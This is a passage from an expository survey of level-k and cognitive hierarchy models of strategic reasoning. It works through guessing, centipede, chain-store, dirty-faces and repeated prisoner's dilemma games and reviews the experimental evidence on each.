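- If she thinks Bob can manage three steps but believes that she can manage only one, she expects him to name 18, and she names 17.

An observer who saw only the 18 would conclude that Ann was a level-2 thinker. The example also allows players to believe that they face someone cleverer than themselves, which the simpler models oddly rule out.

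Alaoui and Penta tested the theory on 120 students in Barcelona. Some sessions separated mathematics and science students from humanities students, and others separated high scorers on a test from low scorers. The students played against members of both groups. They chose numbers that reflected more steps of reasoning when the bonus was larger and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent's identity mattered more when the incentives to reason were weaker.

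Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, tested when the limit itself determines behaviour. They gave subjects a tutorial on the strategic structure of the game, with no information about how people usually play it, and then had them play again against opponents who had not taken the tutorial. If Ann had named 17 only because she expected 18 from Bob, the tutorial should change nothing, since Bob has learned nothing new. If she now names a lower number, she must have been at her limit before. The limit did bind for a large fraction of subjects when they faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated. However, some people may change their answer after a lesson simply to show that they followed it, which weakens the inference.

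*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* reports an experiment that points more towards beliefs. The benchmark is that players are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on without end. At least 60 percent of subjects departed from this benchmark for reasons other than a limited ability to reason about others. The two results are compatible if many people can reason further than they usually do, and reach their limit only against someone they think is better at reasoning.

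### Thinking time and complicated payoff tables

If each level takes another step of reasoning, higher levels should take longer. Rubinstein found in 2007 that people who guessed 33, 34 or 22 in the guessing game took longer than others. *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* (Gill and Prowse, 2022) reports on 780 students who played the game in groups of three for ten rounds, with a target of 70 percent of the average and $6 for the winner of each round. Students with higher estimated levels thought for longer on average, and those who thought longer won more rounds. Scores on a test of cognitive ability did not predict thinking time.

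But when the same student thought for longer than usual in a given kind of situation, the student won less often and tended to move away from equilibrium. A long pause may therefore reflect deep reasoning in one person and confusion in another. The students chose how long to think, so neither pattern shows what would happen if they had more time. Experimenters can impose a time limit, and according to Gill and Prowse, a limit of 15 seconds led to fewer sophisticated choices in the 11–20 game. But a limit also changes what players expect of their hurried opponents, so it doesn't isolate a player's own reasoning.

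Gill and Prowse classified situations by what had happened in the previous round and measured each situation's complexity by average thinking time. Some students varied their thinking time a lot between simple and complex situations, while others hardly did. Each additional level of reasoning raised the chance that a student was in the first group by about three percentage points.

Other experiments change the payoffs directly. In a ring game, each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in a chain. The last player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever anyone else does. The player before them needs one step of reasoning about others, the player before that needs two, and so on. In a recent experiment of this kind, subjects faced only a computerised opponent, so differences in their beliefs about other people could not affect the result. They reached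 higher levels when the numbers in the payoff tables had lower entropy, which roughly means they were less varied, and when a dominant action was easy to spot. Experience with strategic games also raised levels. Subjects reached higher levels when the equilibrium required more steps too, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed personal limit but would make sense if people think further when a game requires it.

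### Is a level a property of the person?

Critics object first that the modeller has to assume what level 0 does. In the guessing game, 50 is a natural choice, but if players could name any number, there would be no midpoint to start from. Labels can also matter. In hide-and-seek games, one player hides a prize in one of several labelled places and the other looks for it. Georganas and colleagues report that Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri could fit behaviour in these games with levels 0 to 4, but that the fit seemed to depend on assuming that level 0 favours the places that stand out. The theory then needs an account of what stands out, which the theory of focal points also lacks.

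One answer is to use games in which the assumption about level 0 hardly matters. In the modified 11–20 game, 19 is the best reply both to 20 and to a number drawn at random, so level 1 and every level above it are the same under either assumption. Such games allow players' levels to be measured with little dependence on the assumption, but this doesn't help predict behaviour in games that lack the property.

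A second objection is that the same person's level changes from game to game. Georganas and colleagues had subjects play four matrix games, called undercutting games, and six two-person guessing games. Individual levels were moderately persistent across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games, where even the ranking of subjects by level was unstable. Quizzes of general and strategic intelligence mostly failed to predict subjects' levels. When the experimenters changed one guessing game so that it had a dominant action, behaviour as a whole hardly changed, and very few subjects chose that action even though it was the best response to any belief about the other player.

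An earlier study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford found that many people played two-person guessing games exactly as one of the levels prescribes. Its subjects received longer instructions and had to pass a test on finding best replies. Georganas and colleagues suggest that this preparation led the subjects to use level-k reasoning. If so, level-k reasoning would be one rule of thumb among several, not a general description of how people think about games.

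According to Alaoui and Penta's theory, a player's level should change with the stakes, the difficulty of the game and the opponent, so unstable levels aren't evidence against step-by-step reasoning. The strength of this defence depends on how well the theory predicts those changes, and nobody independently measured how much effort reasoning took in the two-person guessing games.

The distribution of levels in a population is often steadier than the level of any one person. In most of the data sets Camerer and colleagues examined, a single τ for all the games fitted almost as well as a separate τ for each game. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri's survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, concludes that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

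The remaining difficulty is that one choice may fit several levels. In Arad and Rubinstein's original 11–20 game, a tie earns no bonus, so the best reply to 11 is 20 and the best replies cycle. A player who names 19 may be level 1, level 11 or level 21. The tie bonus in the modified version removes the cycle. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, shows that every level from 1 upwards names 0 in the two-person guessing game, because the lower of two numbers always wins. Even in large groups, a guess of 22 is level 2 in the level-k model but level 5 or higher in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5.

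Liu also proves a more general result about players who can reason without limit. If it is common knowledge that a level-k player believes all others to be at lower levels, in the proportions of the cognitive hierarchy, then except in special cases these players choose exactly as the cognitive hierarchy predicts. Choices in a single game therefore can't show whether a player is unable to reason further or sees no reason to, so experiments on the question have to change the opponent or teach the player something between two rounds of the same game.

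### Comparison with a neural network

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few games, many of them designed to distinguish between levels of reasoning. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 computer-generated games. Each game had two players with two actions each, and payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points. The 4,673 participants each played 20 games, with no feedback between games.

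Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action from the payoffs alone, with no theory of how people reason. They scored each theory from 0 percent (guessing at random) to 100 percent (predicting as well as the network).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with noisy choices and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |
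| Mixture of levels and noise that both vary from game to game | 97% |

With this kind of noise, people are more likely to choose the better action when its advantage is larger. The probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), where d is the expected utility of A minus that of B and η measures how reliably the person responds to that difference. If η is 0.2, a person chooses the better action 88 percent of the time when its advantage is 10 and 55 percent of the time when its advantage is 1.

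The strict level-k model, in which everyone above level 0 best responds exactly, does not score well. Most of the improvement from 82 to 96 percent came from letting the noise depend on the payoff table, with small neural networks setting its size for each game. Letting the mixture of levels vary as well added one more point. So in these games the payoff table mainly affects how reliably people find a best reply, and has much less effect on how many steps of reasoning they take. But with only two actions, many levels make the same choice, so differences in depth are hard to detect.

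Zhu and colleagues then identified the features of a game that go with noisier choices and combined them into an index of complexity. These features include the number of reasoning steps that the equilibrium requires, the difficulty of the trade-offs between the two actions, the spread of the payoffs and the inequality between the players. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, although the correlation was modest, at 0.21. In a second experiment with 500 new games, the correlation was 0.23. People also reported being less sure of their choices in the more complex games, and those choices responded less to differences in expected payoff. A researcher who infers levels directly from choices could mistake this weaker response for shallower reasoning, because a level-2 player who often misjudges the best reply can look like a level-0 player.

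## Levels of reasoning in sequential games

In a sequential game, players see earlier moves, which are evidence about how the others reason. A player who expects a level-1 opponent may see that opponent make a move no level-1 player would make. A level-k model of a sequential game therefore has to specify what each level does at every point where it might move, and what players conclude when a move surprises them.

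### A four-move centipede game

Much of the work on levels of reasoning in sequential games uses the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981 to show how counter-intuitive backward induction can be. Ken Binmore coined the name for a version with a hundred moves. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. In the version below, the pot doubles with every pass, and the larger part is always four times the smaller. Ann has the first and third moves, and Bob has the second and fourth.

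| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann takes at move 1** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Bob takes at move 2** | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Ann takes at move 3** | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| **Bob takes at move 4** | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| **Nobody takes** | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Bob would take at move 4, because $3.20 is more than $1.60. Ann would therefore take at move 3 and get $1.60 instead of $0.80, Bob would take at move 2 and get $0.80 instead of $0.40, and Ann would take at move 1 and get $0.40 instead of $0.20. Under backward induction, they get a total of $0.50 when they could have had $8.

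Now suppose that level-0 players take or pass with equal probability whenever it is their turn, and work upwards:

- A level-1 Ann expects a random Bob. Passing at move 3 brings her 0.80 or 6.40, which averages 3.60 and beats taking 1.60. Passing at move 1 brings her 0.20 or that 3.60, which averages 1.90 and beats 0.40. She passes both times. A level-1 Bob takes at move 4. At move 2, passing brings him 0.40 or 3.20, an average of 1.80, so he passes there.
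- A level-2 Ann expects Bob to pass and then take. She passes at move 1 and takes at move 3, just before he would. A level-2 Bob expects Ann to pass both times, so he does the same as at level 1.
- A level-3 Ann has the same expectation as a level-2 Ann and plays the same way. A level-3 Bob expects Ann to take at move 3, so he takes at move 2.
- A level-4 Ann expects Bob to take at move 2, so she takes at move 1. All higher levels take at their first opportunity too.

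So Ann has to be at level 4 to play as backward induction prescribes. At level 1, she plays exactly like someone who has never thought about Bob and wants the 6.40.

### Depth of reasoning and the number of subgames

Suppose the game stops after Bob's first move, and Ann gets 1.60 and Bob 0.40 if both pass. A level-1 Ann still passes, because she expects 0.90 from passing, the average of 0.20 and 1.60. A level-1 Bob takes, so a level-2 Ann takes at once. The two-move game therefore unravels at level 2, and the four-move game unravels at level 4. If the pot doubles twice more, the six-move game unravels at level 6. Players take early only if they expect the other to take at the next move, so each extra level makes taking start one move earlier.

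In the centipede game, play reaches a given move only if every player has passed until then. Each move therefore begins exactly one subgame, and no two subgames are equivalent. In this game, the depth of reasoning needed for equilibrium play grows one for one with the number of subgames, whether one counts all subgames or counts equivalent ones only once.

The level of reasoning a player needs to take at the first move depends on the game's payoffs and structure. In the linear centipede game, the larger share always exceeds the smaller by 1, and each pass adds an amount c to both. Suppose c is 0.2. A level-1 player, who expects the opponent to move at random, gets 1 by taking at the first move. Passing yields 0.2 if the opponent takes, and 1.4 if the opponent passes and the player takes next time, for an average of 0.8. The player therefore takes at once, and a hundred-move version needs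 no more reasoning than a two-move version. The same is true whenever c is below 1/3. When c is above 1, passing is best at every move even under backward induction.

In games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, the depth of reasoning needed is at most the number of moves on the longest path through the game, leaving ties aside. The last mover needs one level, the player before needs at most two, and so on. Adding alternatives at each move creates more subgames but doesn't raise this limit. For example, suppose Ann offers Bob a whole number of cents from a dollar, and he accepts or both get nothing. This game has 102 subgames, one for each of the 101 possible offers plus the game itself, but a level-2 Ann already makes the smallest offer that Bob will accept.

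### When a move contradicts a belief

The calculation for the centipede game kept each player's belief fixed from start to finish. Suppose Bob is level 5. He believes that Ann is level 4 and will take at once, but she passes. In the simplest extension of level-k, he still believes she is level 4 despite this, and predicts the rest of her play from that belief. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, call this backward level-k thinking. They propose an alternative, strong level-k thinking, in which players assign to each opponent the highest level below their own that fits the moves so far. Bob then decides that Ann is level 3. He still takes, because a level-3 Ann would take at move 3. Revising beliefs this way never changes how anyone plays this centipede game.

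Suppose Ann can stay at home, which gives her 2, or go out. If she goes out, she and Bob each pick one of two restaurants without consulting each other. Meeting at her favourite gives her 3 and him 1, meeting at his gives her 1 and him 3, and missing each other gives both nothing. A level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose at random, so she expects at most 1.5 from going out and stays at home.

If Ann goes out, a level-2 Bob with a fixed belief still thinks she is level 1. A level-1 Ann who found herself out would pick her own favourite, so Bob goes there too. A level-3 Ann foresees this, goes out and gets 3. If Bob revises his belief, he concludes that Ann must be choosing at random, because no level-1 Ann would have gone out. He then picks his own favourite, which is worth 1.5 to him on average. A level-3 Ann who foresees this stays at home, as Ann does at all other levels from 1 upwards.

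Forward induction means reading an opponent's past moves as a sign of what they will do next. In this example, a Bob who uses the standard forward-induction argument reaches the same conclusion as the Bob who does not revise, because giving up a sure 2 makes sense for Ann only if she is going for the 3. Schipper and Zhou reanalyse three earlier experiments on games of this form. They aim to find out which features real reasoning has by comparing models that differ in one feature at a time, not to show that strong level-k beats all other models.

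### Updating over all the lower levels

*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends the cognitive hierarchy model to sequential games. In this dynamic cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player begins with the same beliefs about the lower levels as in the one-shot model and updates them by Bayes' rule after each move. Level-0 players choose at random at every turn, so every available move has a positive probability, and the model needs no special rule for updating beliefs after unexpected moves.

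Updating can change what a player does. In the four-move game with an average of τ = 1.5 steps, a level-2 Ann starts with weights of 0.4 on a level-0 Bob and 0.6 on a level-1 Bob. If she kept those weights at move 3, she would expect him to pass at move 4 with probability 0.2. Passing would then be worth 1.92 to her, and she would pass. But Bob has already passed once, which a level-1 Bob was certain to do and a level-0 Bob would do with probability 0.5, so the probability that he is level-0 drops to 0.25. Passing is now worth only 1.50, so she takes the 1.60.

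The random players also limit the unravelling. At move 2, Bob should take only if he thinks the probability that Ann will take at move 3 is above 6/7. With τ = 1.5, even a Bob of the highest level puts that probability at only 56 percent, because so many Anns are level 0 or level 1. So no Bob above level 0 takes at move 2, and no Ann above level 0 takes at move 1. In the standard level-k model, level 4 was enough for Ann to take at move 1. Lin and Palfrey prove that in linear centipede games, taking at a given move requires at least one more level than taking at the next move, and that no level may be high enough for sufficiently early moves. They also prove that the unravelling reaches the first move if τ is high enough.

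Players can learn more in a longer game. Each time Bob passes, Ann halves the weight she puts on his being random. In a linear game with c = 0.8, Ann takes at her last turn at some level of reasoning only if the share of level-0 players is below 4/11 in the four-move version, or below 8/15 in the six-move version.

Sophisticated players do not always end up following backward induction. In one of Lin and Palfrey's examples, the second player can take a certain 5 or enter a branch that never pays them more than 3. If they enter it, the first player can take 6 or let the second player choose between an outcome worth 10 to the first player and 2 to the second, and one worth 3 to each. Under backward induction, the first player takes the 6. But a strategic second player would have taken the 5, so every strategic first player concludes that the opponent is choosing at random, expects 6.5 on average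 from letting them choose, and does so. This holds however rare random players are, although play reaches this point less often when they are rarer. Lin and Palfrey concede that this inference is extreme, since the second player may have been a strategic person who made a mistake. If players at all levels sometimes made mistakes, no move could rule out a level for good.

Because players infer each other's levels of reasoning, a player can benefit from appearing to reason at a lower level. In Selten's chain-store game, one store owner faces a series of competitors. If a competitor stays out, the competitor gets 3 and the owner gets 10. If a competitor enters, the owner can fight, which gives both 0, or cooperate, which gives each 4. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the owner always cooperates.

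Lin and Palfrey work out the case in which 10 percent of players are level 0, 15 percent level 1, 60 percent level 2 and 15 percent level 3. Level-2 competitors stay out once the owner has fought, because they think only a level-0 owner, who acts at random, would fight. A level-3 owner knows this. Fighting once lowers its payoff by 4 now and raises it by 6 later if the next competitor is level 2. Even with only one more competitor to come, fighting is worthwhile if the owner thinks the probability that this competitor is level 2 is above 2/3. With these shares the probability is 0.60/0.85, or about 71 percent, so the owner fights. Earlier theories explained such fighting by assuming that some owners have unusual payoffs. In this model everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, and the owner fights so that competitors will take it for a level-0 player.

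Liu shows that the equivalence between the hierarchy and players who can reason without limit also holds in this model, provided those players keep believing that the others are rational for as long as the observed moves allow it.

### Merging equivalent strategies

Merging strategies that always lead to the same play, as in Neyman's reduced strategies, can change the dynamic model's predictions. Experimenters routinely merge such strategies. They often ask subjects for a whole plan in advance, and in a centipede game they usually ask only at which turn, if any, the subject would take.

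In the four-move game, each player has two turns and so four full strategies. Two of these take at the first turn and differ only in what the player would do at the second, which is then never reached. A level-0 player who decides at random at each turn takes at the first with probability 1/2, takes at the second with probability 1/4, and never takes with probability 1/4. If the two equivalent strategies are merged, three remain, and a random player picks each with probability 1/3. Random players then pass at the first turn with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, which gives players who allow for them more reason to pass too.

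With τ = 1.5, this is enough to change what a level-2 Ann does. If she chooses a plan from the merged list, taking at move 3 is worth 1.41 to her and never taking is worth 1.47, so she never takes. When the moves come in turn, the two plans are worth 1.32 and 1.24, so she takes at move 3. In the merged version, Ann must be at least level 3 to take at move 3, and a quarter of the population is level 2. Lin and Palfrey prove that in linear centipede games, whatever the distribution of levels, taking at a given move never requires a higher level in the sequential version than in the merged one.

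Battigalli, in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, attributes the whole effect to how the model represents random play. If players choose simultaneously from the full list of strategies, the cognitive hierarchy gives the same prediction as in the sequential game. The prediction changes only when equivalent strategies are merged into one.

In an example from Battigalli, Ann can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. If she continues, both get 7 when Bob chooses c and then a, and nothing otherwise. A level-1 Ann expects a random Bob to get both choices right a quarter of the time, so continuing is worth 1.75 and she stops. If Bob instead makes a single choice among "c then a", "c then b" and "d", his real options are the same, but Ann expects him to choose correctly a third of the time, so continuing is worth 2.33 and she continues.

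Nash equilibrium does not change when equivalent strategies are merged, and theorists have long regarded that as a virtue. Level-k models, by contrast, predict that a player's choice can depend on how many equivalent strategies a careless opponent has. It is hard to see why thoughtful people should care about that number, but the prediction is precise and differs from that of equilibrium theory, so experimenters can test it.

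### Private information

When players have private information, a player's move is evidence of both what they know and how they reason. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) applies the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model to the dirty-faces game. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a clean or a dirty face with equal probability, and each sees only the other's. Someone announces that at least one face is dirty. In each round, each player can wait or claim to have a dirty face. A player who makes the claim gains if it is true and loses if it is false.

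Suppose Ann and Bob both have dirty faces. If Ann's were clean, Bob would see that, know that his own was dirty, and claim to be dirty in round one. When he waits, she concludes that her face is dirty and claims in round two. Equilibrium predicts this whatever the payoffs, and the prediction depends on Ann trusting that Bob would have made that inference.

In the dynamic model, how much Ann learns from Bob's silence depends on her level. A level-1 Ann thinks he chooses at random and learns nothing. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 Ann puts the probability that she is clean at 20 percent after one round of silence and at 12.5 percent after two. A level-3 Ann already puts it at 14 percent after one round, because she believes that fewer people choose at random. Higher levels therefore tend to claim sooner, and claims spread over several rounds instead of all coming in round two.

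Two early experiments, by Roberto Weber in 2001 and by Ralph-Christopher Bayer and Mickey Chan in 2007, found that about half of the subjects could not manage two steps of this reasoning. When Lin refitted Bayer and Chan's data, the dynamic model explained them significantly better than the one-shot cognitive hierarchy did. It did about as well as an equilibrium model in which players understand one another correctly but make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. In a later experiment, Lin (2024) had people play two strategically equivalent versions of the game, and their behaviour differed between the versions in line with the dynamic model's predictions.

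### What people do in centipede games

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment in 1992. Their four-move game used the payoffs above, in dollars, and they also ran a six-move version and one with higher stakes. Subjects played up to ten times, with a new partner each time. Of the 662 games in all versions, 37 ended at the first move and 23 went all the way to the end. Theorists still fit new models to these data, for example in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021).

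The table compares the 281 plays of the four-move game with the two models' predictions for τ = 1.5, including random players in both.

| Share of games ending at | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | 7% | 36% | 37% | 15% | 5% |
| **Level-k** | 18% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| **Dynamic cognitive hierarchy** | 11% | 10% | 44% | 33% | 2% |
| **Subgame-perfect equilibrium** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

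Both models fit the data far better than equilibrium does, but neither fits well. The dynamic model's largest error is at move 2, where it predicts that strategic Bobs take only if τ is above about 3.2, twice the usual estimate. Yet 38 percent of the subjects who reached that move took. Level-k comes closer at move 2 but predicts too much taking at move 1.

Experience may account for part of the gap, because these models describe a first encounter and the subjects had up to ten. In Teck-Hua Ho and Xuanming Su's (2013) model of repeated play, players keep a fixed belief during each centipede game, as in backward level-k. Between games, they revise their beliefs about how common each level is, based on how past games ended, and choose a new level for themselves. Players thus adjust their level to the opponents they expect, much as in Alaoui and Penta's account of one-shot games. Lin and Palfrey's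 players learn within a single game and foresee what they will learn, whereas Ho and Su's learn only from one game to the next. The two kinds of learning could easily coexist.

In 1998, Rosemarie Nagel and Fang-Fang Tang had subjects choose plans for a twelve-move game from a list that merged equivalent plans. Only 0.5 percent of outcomes matched the equilibrium. They suspected that people might play differently if they made their moves in turn, but did not test this.

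In 2020, Bernardo García-Pola, Nagore Iriberri and Jaromír Kovářík compared move-by-move play with advance plans in four games. One group of 352 people each played one of the games move by move. Another group of 151 people chose plans for 16 games, including these four, without learning the outcomes. Lin and Palfrey reanalysed the first play of each game. Their model predicts that people take earlier in the move-by-move version of three of the games, and it makes no firm prediction for the fourth. The predicted difference was clear in two of the three (p = 0.001 and p = 0.003) and weaker in the third (p = 0.084). In the fourth game, people took slightly later when playing move by move, but the difference was well within chance.

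Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa had earlier compared plans with move-by-move play and found no difference. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as a plausible reason, that subjects in the earlier study used one method right after the other on the same game and may have repeated themselves. A 2011 survey of 29 studies, covering many kinds of games, also found mixed evidence, with no difference between the two methods in 16 studies, a difference in four and mixed results in nine.

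Hu and colleagues designed their own experiment around the theory. After estimating τ at 1.25 from a pilot with 16 people, they chose six centipede games with six moves each. The dynamic model predicted a large effect of merging in three of the games and a small one in the other three. In the main experiment, 192 people in California played all six games in three ways: move by move, with a full plan that covered even turns they would never reach, and with a plan chosen from the merged list.

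| | Average move at which the game ended |
|---|---|
| **Move by move** | 3.859 |
| **Full plan** | 3.861 |
| **Merged plan** | 4.002 |

Games with merged plans ended later than games in either of the other two versions (p = 0.044 and p = 0.025), counting a game in which nobody took as ending at move 7. The other two versions hardly differed. This is the pattern one would expect from the dynamic model and Battigalli's note. General worries about plans, such as the idea that people decide more coolly in advance, do not easily explain it, because a full plan is also made in advance and it left the average ending move unchanged.

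The effect is small, though, at about a seventh of a move, and it was no larger in the games chosen to show it. Compared with move-by-move play, the merged version delayed the end by 0.12 of a move in the "large" games and by 0.17 in the "small" ones. Subjects always played the move-by-move version last, because only that version showed them how a game ended. The comparison between the two kinds of plan, whose order varied, is therefore cleaner. Hu and colleagues then added noisy choice, of the kind Zhu and colleagues used, to the dynamic model. The combined model fitted the data better than the dynamic model alone and also accounted for the sizes of the effects.

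### Caring about the other player's payoff

McKelvey and Palfrey had explained their results without assuming any limit on reasoning. In their explanation, a few people are altruists who always pass, and everybody knows this. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early, hoping to meet an altruist or to be mistaken for one. Few altruists are needed, because in the four-move game Ann should pass at move 3 if the chance that Bob will pass at move 4 is above 1/7. The same threshold applies to Bob at move 2 and to Ann at move 1, for the chance that the other player will pass next.

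The last move offers the best evidence for this view. Bob has nobody left to predict there, so shallow reasoning can't explain a pass. About a quarter of the subjects who reached the last move passed, giving up $1.60 so that their partner got $5.60 more. Someone who values another person's dollar at 29 cents or more would do that. Level-k models have to treat these subjects' choices as random. Because some subjects passed at the last move, passing at move 3 was worth about $2.18 on average, against $1.60 for taking, but 65 percent of the subjects who had that move took.

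The two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart at Ann's moves, because an altruistic Ann and a level-1 Ann both pass every time. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) combined the explanations by trying two versions of level 0, one random and one altruistic. With the payoffs above, levels 1 to 4 have the same plans whether level 0 plays randomly or always passes.

Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, suggest that some apparent altruists are just chasing the largest payoff without considering what the other player will do. Such a person always passes as first mover but takes at the last move as second mover, which an altruist would not do. In their simulations, agents copy successful strategies and make errors at each step of reasoning. The backward-induction strategy died out.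 With errors set to match Kawagoe and Takizawa's data, most agents ended up at level 1 when selection was strong. With the smaller errors that match McKelvey and Palfrey's data, between 60 and 68 percent were at level 2. The simulations included no penalty for thinking, but deep reasoning lost out because each extra step added to the errors of the steps before. These results show that payoff-chasing could survive in a population, but they don't show that subjects were doing it.

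Other results are hard to explain by altruism alone. In two of Hu and colleagues' games, the pot never grows. It starts split equally, and each pass only makes the split more unequal, so a player who wants to increase the total or keep the split fair has no reason to pass. Yet some players did pass, and in both games play ended significantly later with merged plans than move by move. The same 192 people faced the same payoffs under all three methods of asking for their choices, so their concern for one another can't explain why merging equivalent plans changed when they stopped.

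## Levels of reasoning about repeated-game strategies

In the centipede game, players at different levels stop at different moves, so a player's moves give some clue to their level. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player above level 0 defects. A level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose at random, so she defects because that averages 3, while cooperating averages 1.5. At level 2 and above, she expects Bob to defect, and defecting is still her best choice. A researcher who applies level-k to each round separately therefore predicts that all these players will defect in every round, and cannot tell a level-1 player from a level-5 player.

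Round-by-round levels work better in games where the levels choose different actions. Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), in *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, used them to classify subjects who played a three-action game 20 times. For the dilemma, the remedy is to apply the levels to whole strategies. A level-0 Bob draws a strategy at random from a list, a level-1 Ann chooses the best reply to a level-0 Bob, and a level-2 Ann chooses the best reply to a level-1 Bob. Nearly all the strategies researchers put on such lists are small automata, so this model combines small automata with a few steps of reasoning.

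### What is on the list

Suppose the list contains always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.75. The table shows the expected total payoff for each strategy against each possible opponent. The last column adds always cooperate to the list.

| | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Average of three | Always cooperate | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
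| **Always defect** | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.67 | 20 | 10 |
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9.75 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9.75 |

When the list contains only always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, every player above level 0 chooses grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Alessandro Castagnetti and Eugenio Proto found the same for the payoffs in their experiment. Adding always cooperate, a one-state machine that no player above level 0 would choose, makes level-1 players always defect, because exploiting an opponent who never retaliates is so profitable. Level-2 players expect defection and defect too, as does every higher level.

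The list matters so much because higher levels can cooperate only if level-0 players sometimes react to what others do. If level-0 players tossed a coin in every round, nothing Ann did would affect Bob's later moves, and every level from 1 up would always defect, as in the round-by-round version.

Wunder, Littman and Stone (2009), in *Communication, credibility and negotiation using a cognitive hierarchy model*, worked out theoretical chains of best replies to whole strategies for the finitely repeated dilemma. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), they found the best reply to a population of players at different levels by treating the task as a decision problem in which the player must infer the opponent's hidden strategy from their moves. In a second game, players could also send non-binding promises and threats. When the model gave enough weight to sophisticated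 opponents, players using the best replies disclosed their intentions truthfully and treated the other side's messages as credible, while still probing for weaknesses to exploit. A later model by Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, in *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning*, instead estimates the depth of reasoning in a population from observed play.

### Ten strategies and a question about beliefs

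None of the work above measures the levels of real people. Gill and Rosokha (2026) measured them in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, using data from an experiment they had reported in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024). They know of no earlier study that measures levels over whole strategies in a repeated game.

Their 394 subjects, students at Purdue University, each played 25 supergames with randomly changing partners and a 75 percent chance of another round. Mutual defection paid 25, a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator got 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. It is an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger at all three payoffs, but only just at 32, where the probability of another round must be at least 0.72.

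Subjects did not choose round by round. At the start of each supergame they picked one of ten strategies, and the computer played it out on the screen. None of the ten needs more than three states:

| States | Strategies on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | Always defect; always cooperate; choose at random in every round |
| 2 | Grim trigger; tit-for-tat; tit-for-tat that opens with defection |
| 3 | Lenient grim trigger, which punishes only after two defections in a row; tit-for-two-tats; two-tits-for-tat, which cooperates only if the other cooperated in both of the last two rounds; grim trigger that opens with defection |

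Eight of these are the strategies that earlier studies most often estimated from people's choices. Before the first supergame, subjects played ten practice games against themselves, read the descriptions for three minutes and spent five minutes trying out pairs of strategies against each other.

In the first and last supergames, subjects also stated how likely they thought the other player was to choose each of the ten strategies. In the first supergame, they did not know this question was coming until they had chosen their own strategy, so it could not influence their choice. They earned more the closer their answer was to the other player's choice.

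Gill and Rosokha need subjects' stated beliefs to identify their levels because different levels can lead to the same choice. When mutual cooperation paid 32, always defecting was the best reply to an opponent who picks from the list at random, so level 1 should choose it. It was also the best reply to someone who always defects, so level 2 should choose it too. They classify one subject who chose it as level 2 because this subject was certain that the other player would always defect. Another who chose it put half the weight on always defect and half on two-tits-for-tat, beliefs that fit neither level.

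### How much error to allow

Hardly anyone fits a level exactly, so the classification needs a tolerance, η. Level-1 subjects must meet two conditions:

- Their stated beliefs must be close to 10 percent for each strategy. If the other player really did choose at random, these beliefs must have earned at least 1 − η of what the correct beliefs would have earned.
- Their strategy must earn at least 1 − η of what the best reply to their own stated beliefs would earn.

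Level-2 subjects must meet the same condition on choices, but their beliefs must be close to some distribution over the strategies a level-1 player might choose, allowing for the same error.

Gill and Rosokha choose the η at which the largest share of subjects fits exactly one level, because almost nobody fits either level when η is near zero and almost everybody fits both when it is large. The chosen value was 0.113 in the first supergame and 0.118 in the last.

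| | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 only** | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| **Level 2 only** | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| **Both** | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| **Neither** | 30.7% | 34.1% |

A tolerance of 11 percent is generous for beliefs. Under the payment rule, a subject could put 43 percent on always defect, spread the rest evenly, and still count as having level-1 beliefs. A subject who put 10 percent on every strategy, which is exactly the level-1 belief, would also count as having level-2 beliefs if at least five of the ten strategies were acceptable choices for level 1. This helps explain why "both" is the largest group at the start.

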